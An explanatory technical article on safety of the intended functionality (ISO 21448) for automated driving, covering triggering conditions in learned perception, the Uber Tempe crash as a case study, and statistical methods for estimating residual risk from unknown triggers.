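# Finding Unknown Failure Triggers in Learned Perception Before Deployment

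## Why a car can be unsafe when nothing is broken

Automated driving functions do part or all of the driving. Some have been on sale for years, such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. Others drive with nobody at the wheel. Engineers grade these functions from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the system drives under all conditions. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a user must be ready to take over. From Level 4, the system must also handle problems without the user's help.

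All these functions depend on an electronic picture of the car's surroundings, so they can be dangerous in a way that most earlier car electronics could not. An older brake controller became dangerous when something in it failed, but an AEB system can brake for no reason on a motorway while every sensor, chip and program in it works as designed, because the design was not good enough for that stretch of road. The car industry calls the absence of unreasonable risk from this source safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers it in ISO 21448. SOTIF is hard to achieve because developers cannot list in advance every situation in which a design will turn out to be inadequate.

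### Sensing, planning and acting

An automated driving function works in three stages. Sensing turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the objects, lanes and free space around the car. Planning uses that description to choose a manoeuvre, and acting carries it out through the brakes, steering and motor. ISO (2022) lists this sense-plan-act model among the principles of ISO 21448 and provides for separate tests of each stage. The planning software has no access to the road except through the description, so if the description includes a car that does not exist, the software will brake for it even when it has no faults.

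In most current systems, a trained model does much of the sensing. Developers collect images in which people have marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks. Engineers do not write rules for what a vehicle looks like. On a new image, the resulting detector typically outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. Other software follows the boxes from one image to the next and works out distance and speed. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the score equals the probability that the detector is right, least of all for things that were rare or absent in the training images.

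How such outputs lead to braking is easiest to see in a simplified AEB system from an annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the first version of ISO 21448. Three quantities govern it: the probability that an object exists ahead (P_E), the probability of a collision with it (P_C), and the time left before that collision (TTC). The system brakes when all three cross their thresholds together:

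P_E > a, and P_C > b, and TTC < c

where the developer sets a, b and c. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, and a road sign stands 30 metres ahead on the outside of a bend, so that for a moment it is straight in front. The time to collision is 1.5 seconds. If the detector gives the sign the class "vehicle" and a high score, the two probabilities go up as well, and the brakes come on. ISO used a failure of this type in 2019, an AEB system on a highway that misidentifies a road sign as the vehicle in front, to illustrate what a trigger is, and kept the example in 2022.

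Braking for the sign is a false positive, a reaction to a vehicle that is not there. A false negative is a real vehicle that the system misses or discards. Raising the threshold on P_E removes some false positives but adds false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both as long as some signs score higher than some vehicles. Errors can also arise after detection. In one of the 2019 examples, the detector correctly identifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but the software then discards the object because its speed is implausible for a pedestrian.

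With automatic emergency braking (AEB), a false negative leaves an attentive driver roughly where they would be in a car without AEB, whereas a false positive creates a danger that was not there before. At Level 4, there is no driver to compensate for a false negative.

The 2019 text gives special weight to wrong outputs that come with high confidence, since a designer can make the system ignore low-confidence outputs. That is sensible, but the system's own confidence score doesn't identify the errors that get through, so the developer needs another way to find them.

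### Faults and inadequacies

Before ISO 21448, the industry had a standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262. It covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that wears out. Others are systematic, such as a programming error present in every car with the same software. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a severed wire to the brakes or a bug that doubles the braking force.

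A car can misread a road sign even when no wire has come loose and its software runs as designed, because the classifier is not accurate enough for that sign in that place. According to the introduction to ISO 21448:2022, ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 covers cases where the intended functionality may itself be unsafe because of a functional insufficiency. This may be a gap in the specification (nobody listed an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it) or a limit in performance (a sensor with too short a range).

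ISO acknowledges in the same introduction that an inaccurate classifier could be considered a systematic fault, but says that insufficiencies of this kind need different measures. That seems right for learned perception in particular. A reviewer can find a programming error by comparing the program with its specification, but a trained detector has no written rule for "vehicle" to compare it with, so its inadequacy shows only in what it does with particular inputs.

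Both SOTIF and ISO 26262 can apply to a single component. Developers often cap the force or duration of AEB braking so that a false alarm does less damage. As ISO explained in 2019, the cap is part of the intended behaviour, and whether it is low enough is a SOTIF question. If the software that enforces the cap fails, that is a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. ISO 26262 also gives each hazardous event an integrity level that determines how strict the development has to be. The 2019 SOTIF text assigns no such level, but developers may still use the underlying ratings (how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises, and how well people can control it) to decide how much testing a hazard needs.

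ISO 21448 does not cover hacking or hazards of the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. Other standards cover these, including ISO/SAE 21434 for hacking. ISO 21448 does cover foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate tampering.

### The loop in ISO 21448

Anyone can read the full 2019 version, but the 2022 version is for sale, and only its definitions and front matter, which includes the list of clauses, are free. Both versions arrange the work in the same order from Clause 5 to Clause 12, though some titles differ, and the 2022 version adds a Clause 13. In the 2019 version, only each clause's objectives are binding, and the rest is guidance. A developer complies by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

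In the 2019 text, the loop begins at Clause 5 with a specification. The developer describes the function's purpose, when it is active, its sensors and actuators, and its known limitations. The specification for the AEB system would include the speed range in which it may brake and the kinds of object its detector tends to confuse. The developer adds every later discovery to this document.

In Clause 6, the developer identifies the consequences of a hazardous behavior before looking for its causes. For example, if the car brakes hard on a highway without need, the vehicle behind may run into it. The process would stop here if the braking could cause no harm. Because a collision is possible, the developer also decides at this stage how much of that risk is tolerable and what test result will count as evidence.

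Clause 7 covers the search for triggering conditions (called "triggering events" in 2019), the specific conditions of a scenario that set off the hazardous reaction. Analysts start from known component weaknesses and look for scenarios that would expose them. They also start from road, weather and driver behaviour and look for weaknesses these might reveal. They then judge whether the system's response is acceptable, and a low average rate of hazardous reactions is not enough. ISO's example is a particular structure that always makes the AEB system brake excessively. Such a structure may have little effect on the statistics of a whole fleet, but a commuter who passes it every morning would experience the false alarm each time.

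If the response is unacceptable, Clause 8 calls for a modification. The developer can improve the detector, add a different type of sensor, restrict the conditions in which the function operates, reduce its authority over the car, or hand control to the driver. In the 2019 text's worked example for AEB, the remedy is to limit how long or how hard the system brakes. This doesn't make the detector more accurate, so the car would still brake for the sign, but with less force or for less time.

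Clause 9 covers the test strategy. ISO lists fourteen ways to derive tests, from boundary value analysis to "error guessing based on knowledge or experience", and lets the developer choose the combination. The tests for every later release include triggers that produced hazardous results in earlier testing.

In Clause 10, the developer then tests the system against the sign and every other known trigger, in simulation, on a test track or on the road. In ISO's worked example, the AEB system uses radar, and the known triggers include manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans, all of which can return an echo like that of an obstacle. After modification, the only known trigger the system still reacts to is a moving drink can. The developer accepts this on the assumption that a can rarely moves about in front of a car. The example gives no figure for how rarely, which shows how much judgement the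 process leaves to the people who run it.

Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Its methods include long road tests, fleet tests, randomised inputs and comparison with existing systems, and are meant to show that the risk in real use is not unreasonable. For the AEB example, ISO prescribes an endurance run that represents the target market, in the hope that it will reveal any signs, bridges or cans that matter but that nobody thought of.

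Under Clause 12, the developer reviews all this and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Acceptance requires that the testing covered the specified uses and the identified triggers, that the system can reach a safe fall-back state where it needs one, and that sufficient testing revealed no potentially hazardous behaviour. If the AEB system had braked for a sign during the endurance run, the developer could have recommended conditional acceptance at best, which requires evidence by a set date that the risk is not unreasonable.

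The loop in the 2019 version ends there. The 2022 version adds Clause 13, on operation, and ISO gives field monitoring of SOTIF incidents as an example of work in that phase. The publicly available clause titles mention topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. If owners began to report that the car braked suddenly on one stretch of highway, Clause 13 would cover the handling of those reports.

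Most of the loop deals with triggers that somebody has already identified. New ones can be found through the analysis at Clause 7, through testing at Clauses 10 and 11, or after the sale at Clause 13. The later a trigger is found, the worse the consequences, because finding one by analysis takes some engineering time, while one found in operation has already made customers' cars brake.

### Where the documents stand

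The 2019 document was a publicly available specification, a preliminary form that ISO can issue before a full standard. It was meant chiefly for emergency systems and Level 1 and 2 automation, and it cautioned that higher levels might need additional measures. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the full standard, was published in June 2022 at a price of 227 Swiss francs. It covers all levels of driving automation and revises the definitions, and ISO has withdrawn the 2019 specification. The detailed guidance that anyone can read therefore no longer has official standing, and the corresponding 2022 clauses may be worded differently.

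Work on a second edition of the standard began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry at the German standards institute. The latest recorded step came on 3 July 2026, when ISO opened the study of a working draft, which is an early stage. The 2022 text remains the current standard. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was at working-draft stage in March 2026.

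ISO standards are voluntary, while governments and the United Nations set binding rules. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

The early SOTIF documents cover machine learning only briefly. The 2019 specification has an annex of about two pages on training, and the equivalent part of ISO's 2021 draft is about six pages. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a separate 172-page specification published in December 2024. It gives guidance on safety requirements for trained models, collecting and checking datasets, testing, structuring the safety argument, and retraining and re-approval once cars are in use. It mainly covers machine learning in general, without detailed guidance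 on particular methods such as deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800 also brings together problems that older standards treat separately. It covers inadequate outputs of AI components as well as their systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a misread sign and a worn-out chip fall under the same document when both occur in the same AI component. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and registered the first parts of a full ISO 8800 series on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and a safety lifecycle for any kind of AI technology. Later parts will cover machine learning and other specific methods.

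## What a triggering condition is

In ISO 21448, unsafe behaviour without a fault results from a chain of causes that begins with a triggering condition. ISO defined this in 2022 as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes and the actions and events that link them. The definition takes some care to apply because it identifies a trigger by its effect on a particular system.

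### From trigger to harm

A condition on the road does nothing by itself. It has to activate a functional insufficiency, either in the specification or in performance. The links then follow in this order:

triggering condition → functional insufficiency → output insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → hazardous event → harm

In the earlier example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The triggering condition might be a large sign straight ahead on the outside of a bend, and the functional insufficiency is the detector's low accuracy on such signs. At the bend, the detector outputs a vehicle that does not exist. ISO calls this an output insufficiency because only one element of the system has gone wrong so far. The car then brakes hard on the highway, which is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. If a lorry is following closely, the braking becomes a hazardous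 event, and it leads to harm if the lorry driver cannot stop or swerve in time.

The lorry contributes to the harm but is not part of the trigger, because the car would have braked without it. A test driver whose car brakes for a sign on an empty road has therefore found a trigger, even though nobody was in danger.

A car with an insufficiency of specification may do exactly what its developers asked for and still be unsafe. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control that drives too close to the car in front because its following distance was incompletely specified. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as too little computing power. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of an insufficiency of specification. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between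 two of them. The system cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain them. The trigger is a pedestrian in such an area.

This gap would exist whether engineers wrote the software by hand or trained it. If they trained it, the missing requirement also applies to the data, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that the training set must contain labelled hidden areas. In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of insufficiency a trained detector has. A detector that misses wheelchair users has a performance insufficiency if the requirements mention them, but if they don't, the specification is also insufficient.

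ISO also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour when triggered, from multiple-point insufficiencies, which do so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. The detector's weakness with signs is single-point if the car brakes on the camera's detection alone, but multiple-point if the radar must confirm the vehicle. Fewer signs will make the car brake in the second case, even though the detector is no better, because both sensors must register the sign as a vehicle.

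ISO allows the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition that has not yet been shown to set off the reaction. For example, an analyst may list "low sun behind a traffic light", but it stays potential until a test or a recording shows the system reacting to it. The definition sets no minimum frequency for the reaction, so a sign that causes braking on one pass in 200 could qualify, although a few test drives would probably not reveal it.

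### How triggers differ from related things

Unlike a hardware fault, a trigger causes failures in a system that is still as its developers built it. A safety analysis in the German study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) produced 103 causal scenarios. The analysts then removed those that belong to functional safety, mainly faults in control units and communication networks, leaving 55.

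The line between faults and triggering conditions is less clear for sensors. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) class hardware, calibration and software problems as faults under ISO 26262, and environmental interference under the performance limits and triggers of ISO 21448. They also have a "synergistic" category for combined problems, which often fall under both standards. If a lens housing cracks and mist gets in on a damp morning, the crack is a fault and the damp air is an environmental condition, and an analysis under only one of the standards would not explain the blurred image.

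Some researchers treat triggers as external factors, such as unusual road users, weather and glare in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). That is a good rule of thumb, but it is narrower than ISO's wording, which lets a scene include the car's own tyre pressure and even failures of parts of the system. A condition of the scenario can therefore lie inside the vehicle.

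Triggers can be common or rare. A sign on a busy commuter route can be a trigger, and so can a sofa on a motorway, though rarity affects how much risk each adds. Whether an input is a trigger is also a separate question from how much it differs from the training data. A detector may correctly detect its first pink lorry, then miss an ordinary pedestrian of a kind that appeared thousands of times in training. This can happen if the detector relied on a shortcut, a cue that happened to accompany pedestrians in the training data. Engineers can measure how far an image is from the training data without running the car, but they have to observe the system's response to establish that something is a trigger.

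The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer says the system works. A system that leaves this domain can behave hazardously, for example by continuing to operate after snow begins. But many triggers lie inside the domain, and these are harder to excuse because the developer has said the system can cope there.

Misuse is a trigger only if it helps to cause the hazardous behaviour. ISO calls this direct misuse and gives the example of a driver who switches on a highway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. Falling asleep while supervising is indirect misuse, because it leaves no one to correct the car's steering error but does not cause that error. Indirect misuse is still part of the chain of events that leads to harm, because the system may be required to detect it. In another of ISO's examples, harm requires an inattentive driver,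 one trigger that makes the car follow a wrong path, and a second trigger that stops the monitoring camera from detecting the inattention.

The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so whether something counts as a trigger can depend more on intent than on what the camera sees. A carelessly placed sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign is a trigger, but a sticker that an attacker designs to cause the same error looks more like a case for security engineers, even though the weakness in the detector may be identical.

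### Hard cases

Some conditions are harmful only in combination. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. The trigger is a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road, because the radar detects that vehicle late. Neither an empty curve nor a slower vehicle on a straight road would cause trouble. The definition covers such combinations because a "specific condition" can have several parts, but the number of candidate triggers grows quickly. Forty conditions give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

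Other triggers build up gradually, which ISO's notes explicitly allow. Suppose snow slowly covers a radar and shortens its range from 150 metres. A car at 108 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 64 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. Once the range falls below that, the car can't stop within the distance its radar covers. In a town at 50 km/h, the stopping distance is about 14 metres, and the same snow might do no harm. Because the trigger has no clear starting moment, it is more useful to describe it as a threshold that depends on speed.

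A detector may also miss an object that never affects the drive, such as a parked car in a side street. The vehicle does nothing hazardous, so the conditions behind the miss are not yet a triggering condition in ISO's sense, only a potential one. The developer should not discard the case, because the same conditions might make the detector miss a car in the vehicle's own lane.

The definition is hardest to apply to failures that have no condition a person can name. A detector might find a pedestrian in one image, miss her in the next and find her again in the third, with no visible difference between the images. Something in the second image made the network fail, and one could call that the trigger. ISO's own example comes close to this when it gives the triggering condition for the misread sign as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign", without saying what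 the circumstance is.

A useful trigger needs a description that people can check without knowing how the system reacted, and failures should be more common when the description holds than when it does not. "Whatever makes the network fail" does not qualify, because the only way to recognise the condition is to wait for the failure. Nobody can use it to restrict the system's use, design a test or estimate a frequency. It is harmless as a placeholder, since it records that a cause exists and that somebody should look for it.

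A description of a triggering condition has to cover a group of situations that can recur. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) places triggering conditions in the inputs to the model. Taken literally, that would let a single recorded image count as a trigger. An engineer could replay the image and reproduce the failure every time, but the image is useless as a description because the car will never receive exactly those pixels again. If nobody can find a description that covers recurring situations, the failure still counts against the detector, but the developer has to deal with it as an error rate.

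### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

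| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
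| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it did not infer a crossing path from several seconds of steady movement across the road. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it assigned no goal to unknown objects.

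The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. It had also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe. By a rough calculation, the SUV needed about 27 metres to stop at that limit and had about 22. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, which came at 39 mph (63 km/h).

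SOTIF's terms fit this test vehicle well, although they apply only in hindsight, because ISO didn't publish its first SOTIF document until 2019 and the standard is for series-production vehicles. The system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and it was within its permitted conditions, which included city streets at night and speeds up to 45 mph.

The clearest triggering condition is a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which is an insufficiency of specification. This trigger was common. Operators told investigators they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times.

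The unstable classification is a performance insufficiency, but its trigger is less certain. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk. In its analysis, however, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they might jaywalk, and it treats classification as a separate difficulty. On this evidence, the bicycle at her side and the darkness are both potential triggers.

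The rule that discarded her earlier positions is another gap in the specification. It caused harm only because the classification kept changing. If the system had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, even without a crosswalk. The two weaknesses therefore look like multiple-point insufficiencies.

The wrong classes and paths in the table are the output insufficiencies. The hazardous behaviour was driving on at about 44 mph without slowing for her. The SUV did slow slightly near the end, but for a planned right turn. This behaviour became a hazardous event because she was entering the SUV's lane.

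According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, but this operator was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. Her distraction counts as indirect misuse. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, so it had little chance of catching the habit. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Switching it off counts as a gap in the specification because it changed what the vehicle could do.

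The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator appears near the end of the chain, but the chain shows the order of events, not each party's share of the blame.

Uber later replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. This version kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for jaywalking. It classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Whether her crossing counts as a trigger therefore depends on the software version. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version contained other changes as well, so the replay can't establish which correction made the difference.

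## What "unknown" means and how the remaining risk is estimated

Once a triggering condition is known, engineers can reproduce it, change the system and test the change. ISO 21448 also calls for an argument about the conditions nobody has found. The developer cannot inspect those, so it has to infer how much risk they carry from the system's behavior so far.

### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

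| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The developer tries to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, and from there to Area 1. Suppose a test car unexpectedly brakes for a large sign on the outside of a bend. The scenario starts in Area 3 and moves to Area 2 when an engineer works out what happened. It reaches Area 1 once the developer has improved the detector, or restricted the function enough to prevent harm, and has tested the change. Uber's handling of jaywalkers went through a similar sequence, which included the fatal Tempe crash.

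The goal for Area 2 is to make it acceptably small, with statistical support. Under the 2019 text, developers should shrink Area 3 as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", so ISO accepts that some unknown hazards will remain. ISO makes no further use of Area 4 because its scenarios need no action. That is reasonable for a fixed version of the software, but an update can make a harmless scenario hazardous without anyone noticing, which moves it into Area 3. ISO's sketch of a typical project allows for such setbacks, with the average distance between unintended behaviours growing as engineers fix problems and dropping whenever they add a feature.

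Nobody can give a current example of a scenario in their own Area 3, because identifying it as hazardous moves it to Area 2. The only available examples are scenarios that used to be in Area 3, and the most useful thing to know about them is how often testing still finds new ones. If every week of testing produces new kinds of failure, many more probably remain.

The 2019 text suggests imagining the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it. This picture is helpful, but a count of scenarios does not measure risk, which ISO defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres will together occur once in a million kilometres. A single unknown scenario that occurs once in 10,000 kilometres is a hundred times as frequent. The count also changes with how finely the analyst divides scenarios,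 even though the danger on the road stays the same. "Pedestrian in rain" may be one scenario or twelve, depending on whether the analyst distinguishes drizzle from a downpour.

### Four ways of not knowing

ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, but does not say to whom. In practice, "unknown" covers at least four situations that require different work.

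Sometimes a condition is unknown because nobody imagined it. Some roads have an optical illusion of a child running into the road on their surface, to alert drivers. ISO mentions these pictures because they can also fool a camera system. An engineer who has never heard of them has no reason to test one, and will probably learn of them only by driving where they exist or by talking to someone who has.

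In other cases, the condition is familiar but its effect is unknown. Another of ISO's examples is a heavy woollen coat, which could impair an ultrasonic sensor, though it takes some knowledge of acoustics to suspect this. In such cases, the developer needs to test the effects of known conditions more than to think of new ones.

A combination of familiar conditions can also go unnoticed. For example, ISO recommends collecting data while overtaking a line of trucks whose long shadows cover the passing lane. Engineers may have tested trucks, low sun and overtaking separately but never together.

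Finally, the safety team may not know about a trigger that someone else already knows about. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, yet the design made no allowance for them. A radar supplier may likewise know that its product reacts to metal bridges, but the carmaker may not have asked. Under the 2019 text, carmakers and suppliers should cooperate to find limitations throughout development. This kind of unknown should be the easiest to resolve, since the information already exists.

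The statistical methods below count a failure the same way whether nobody had thought of its trigger, such as a woollen coat, or a supplier had already described it in a memo.

### From tolerable risk to test distance

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that the developer argues is tolerable. A validation target is a test result, such as a number of hours on the road without hazardous behaviour, that the developer uses as evidence that the system meets the criterion. Annex B of ISO's 2019 text shows how to derive the target from the criterion for false alarms in automatic emergency braking (AEB).

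The system in the example operates between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g and may reduce the speed by at most 50 km/h. Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Here, a false alarm counts as hazardous if the braking lasts longer than 340 milliseconds and an attentive driver would see no need for it.

The next step is to find out how often such braking would cause a collision. ISO models two cars travelling at the same speed on a straight road. A computer repeatedly draws the distance between the cars and the rear driver's reaction time from known distributions, and records how often the rear car hits the front one. The result is P(v), the share of false alarms at speed v that end in a collision.

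Traffic statistics supply the tolerable rate. With N cars on the road, an average of K kilometres per car per year, and A_v rear-end collisions per year on roads with speed limit v, the cars travel N × K / A_v kilometres per collision. ISO multiplies this by an assurance coefficient, C_a, to avoid setting the target too low. Since only some false alarms cause a collision, the distance the developer has to cover is

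D = P(v) × C_a × N × K / A_v

In an invented example, ten million cars each drive 12,000 km a year, and there are 24,000 rear-end collisions a year on roads with a 50 km/h limit, or one per 5 million km driven. A coefficient of 2 raises this distance to 10 million km. If a tenth of false alarms at that speed lead to a collision, the system is allowed one false alarm per million km, so D is one million km.

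The acceptance criterion behind the formula is that AEB must not expose its users to a higher risk of rear-end collision than they would accept in a car without it. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 2022 version of this example and pointed out that the benchmark counts all rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, although AEB cannot prevent all of them. Suppose drivers used to cause 100 collisions and AEB prevents 60. If false alarms may cause up to 100 new collisions, these and the remaining 40 could bring the total to 140 while the system still meets its target. A larger safety factor would correct this, but only if someone recognises that it is needed.

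The 2022 standard also has a more general way of doing the conversion. It divides the path from hazardous behaviour to harm into steps and gives each a probability:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the tolerable rate of harm and R_HB the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. The other terms are the probabilities that the situation allows harm, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe enough to count. If these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 (again invented), their product is 0.01. A limit of one serious injury per 100 million km then allows one hazardous braking per million km, and the test becomes a hundred times shorter. An error in any of the three probabilities changes the length of the test by the same factor.

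*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies three faults in this formula. First, some of the probabilities omit conditions they depend on. For example, the severity of an accident can depend on the hazardous behaviour as well as on whether anyone could control the situation. Second, the formula treats one behaviour in isolation, although several can cause the same harm and the developer has to add up their contributions. Third, the example takes the probabilities from field data as if they were the same for every system. Putze and colleagues illustrate this third fault with ice falling from a truck. How often an automated car is behind a truck depends partly on its own route planning, and a car that prefers motorways may well meet more trucks.

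Their replacement adds up the contributions of every combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

This fixes the three faults, but the sum includes only identified combinations, and Putze and colleagues explicitly assume that the harm arises in no other way. Area 3 therefore contributes nothing to the total. A developer who used the bound in a safety argument would have to add a term for the unidentified triggers and estimate it separately.

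### Driving without a failure

Long test drives can provide an estimate of the remaining risk even if the unknown triggers are never identified. If the car drives a long, representative distance without behaving hazardously, its known and unknown triggers combined must be fairly rare.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. By the Poisson distribution, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so one can ask how high λ would have to be for the probability to fall to 5%:

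e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours, kilometres or miles without a failure, the failure rate per unit is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure gives a bound of 3 failures per 1,000 hours. The stopping rule in Annex C of ISO's 2019 text rearranges this formula to give the amount of testing needed. Showing a rate below λ with confidence α requires driving −ln(1 − α)/λ hours, kilometres or miles without unintended behaviour.

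The invented AEB system is allowed one false alarm per million kilometres, so it must drive 3 million km without one to show this with 95% confidence. Driving one million km without a false alarm, the value of D above, gives only 63% confidence. Annex B suggests that a developer who uses cautious inputs may not need a separate allowance for confidence, and can otherwise include one in C_a. Raising confidence from 63% to 95% requires a factor of 3 in C_a, before any allowance for doubtful traffic data.

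A confidence of 95% means a system exactly at the limit would pass such a test 5% of the time. It does not mean a system that passes is 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on what there was reason to believe before the test.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far autonomous cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. They treated each mile as a trial that the car completes without failure with probability R, so that the confidence after n miles is C = 1 − R^n. With R = 1 − 0.0000000109 and C = 95%,

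n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. For such small rates, the formula gives nearly the same answer as 3/n.

That is the shortest possible test, since it allows no deaths. Allowing one death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, assuming the rate is about the same as for human drivers. For injuries, which are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough, which a developer can manage.

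In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) start from an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, roughly that of an average German driver. Under the zero-event bound, showing that a car meets this rate takes 300,000 hours without an accident. They consider such evidence impractical to collect before mass deployment, so they calculate the accident rate from a model. Their simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going fast, and whether a hazard requires braking. In each hazardous state, it may overlook the hazard or detect it late. The frequencies come from recorded driving. The model is useful for comparing operating conditions and for deciding how good perception must be, but a perception failure too rare to appear in the recordings has no effect on the result.

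### Attempts to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance a developer has to drive. One is to measure something more frequent than the failure. An automatic emergency braking system may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. If it makes such a prediction every 1,000 km, and one in 1,000 leads to braking, it brakes wrongly once per million km. The developer can measure the rate of wrong predictions quickly, but the share of predictions that leads to braking is harder to measure because braking is rare. Recordings from an older car could help, but the developer would have to prove that the old and new data produce wrong predictions of the same kind.

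Redundancy could bring much larger savings. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 10,000, and do so independently, they both miss one object in 100 million. But if whatever blinds the camera also blinds the radar in one of every hundred camera misses, the joint failure rate is at least one in a million, a hundred times higher. Unknown triggers make this approach risky, because an analyst cannot check whether two sensors share a weakness that nobody has discovered in either.

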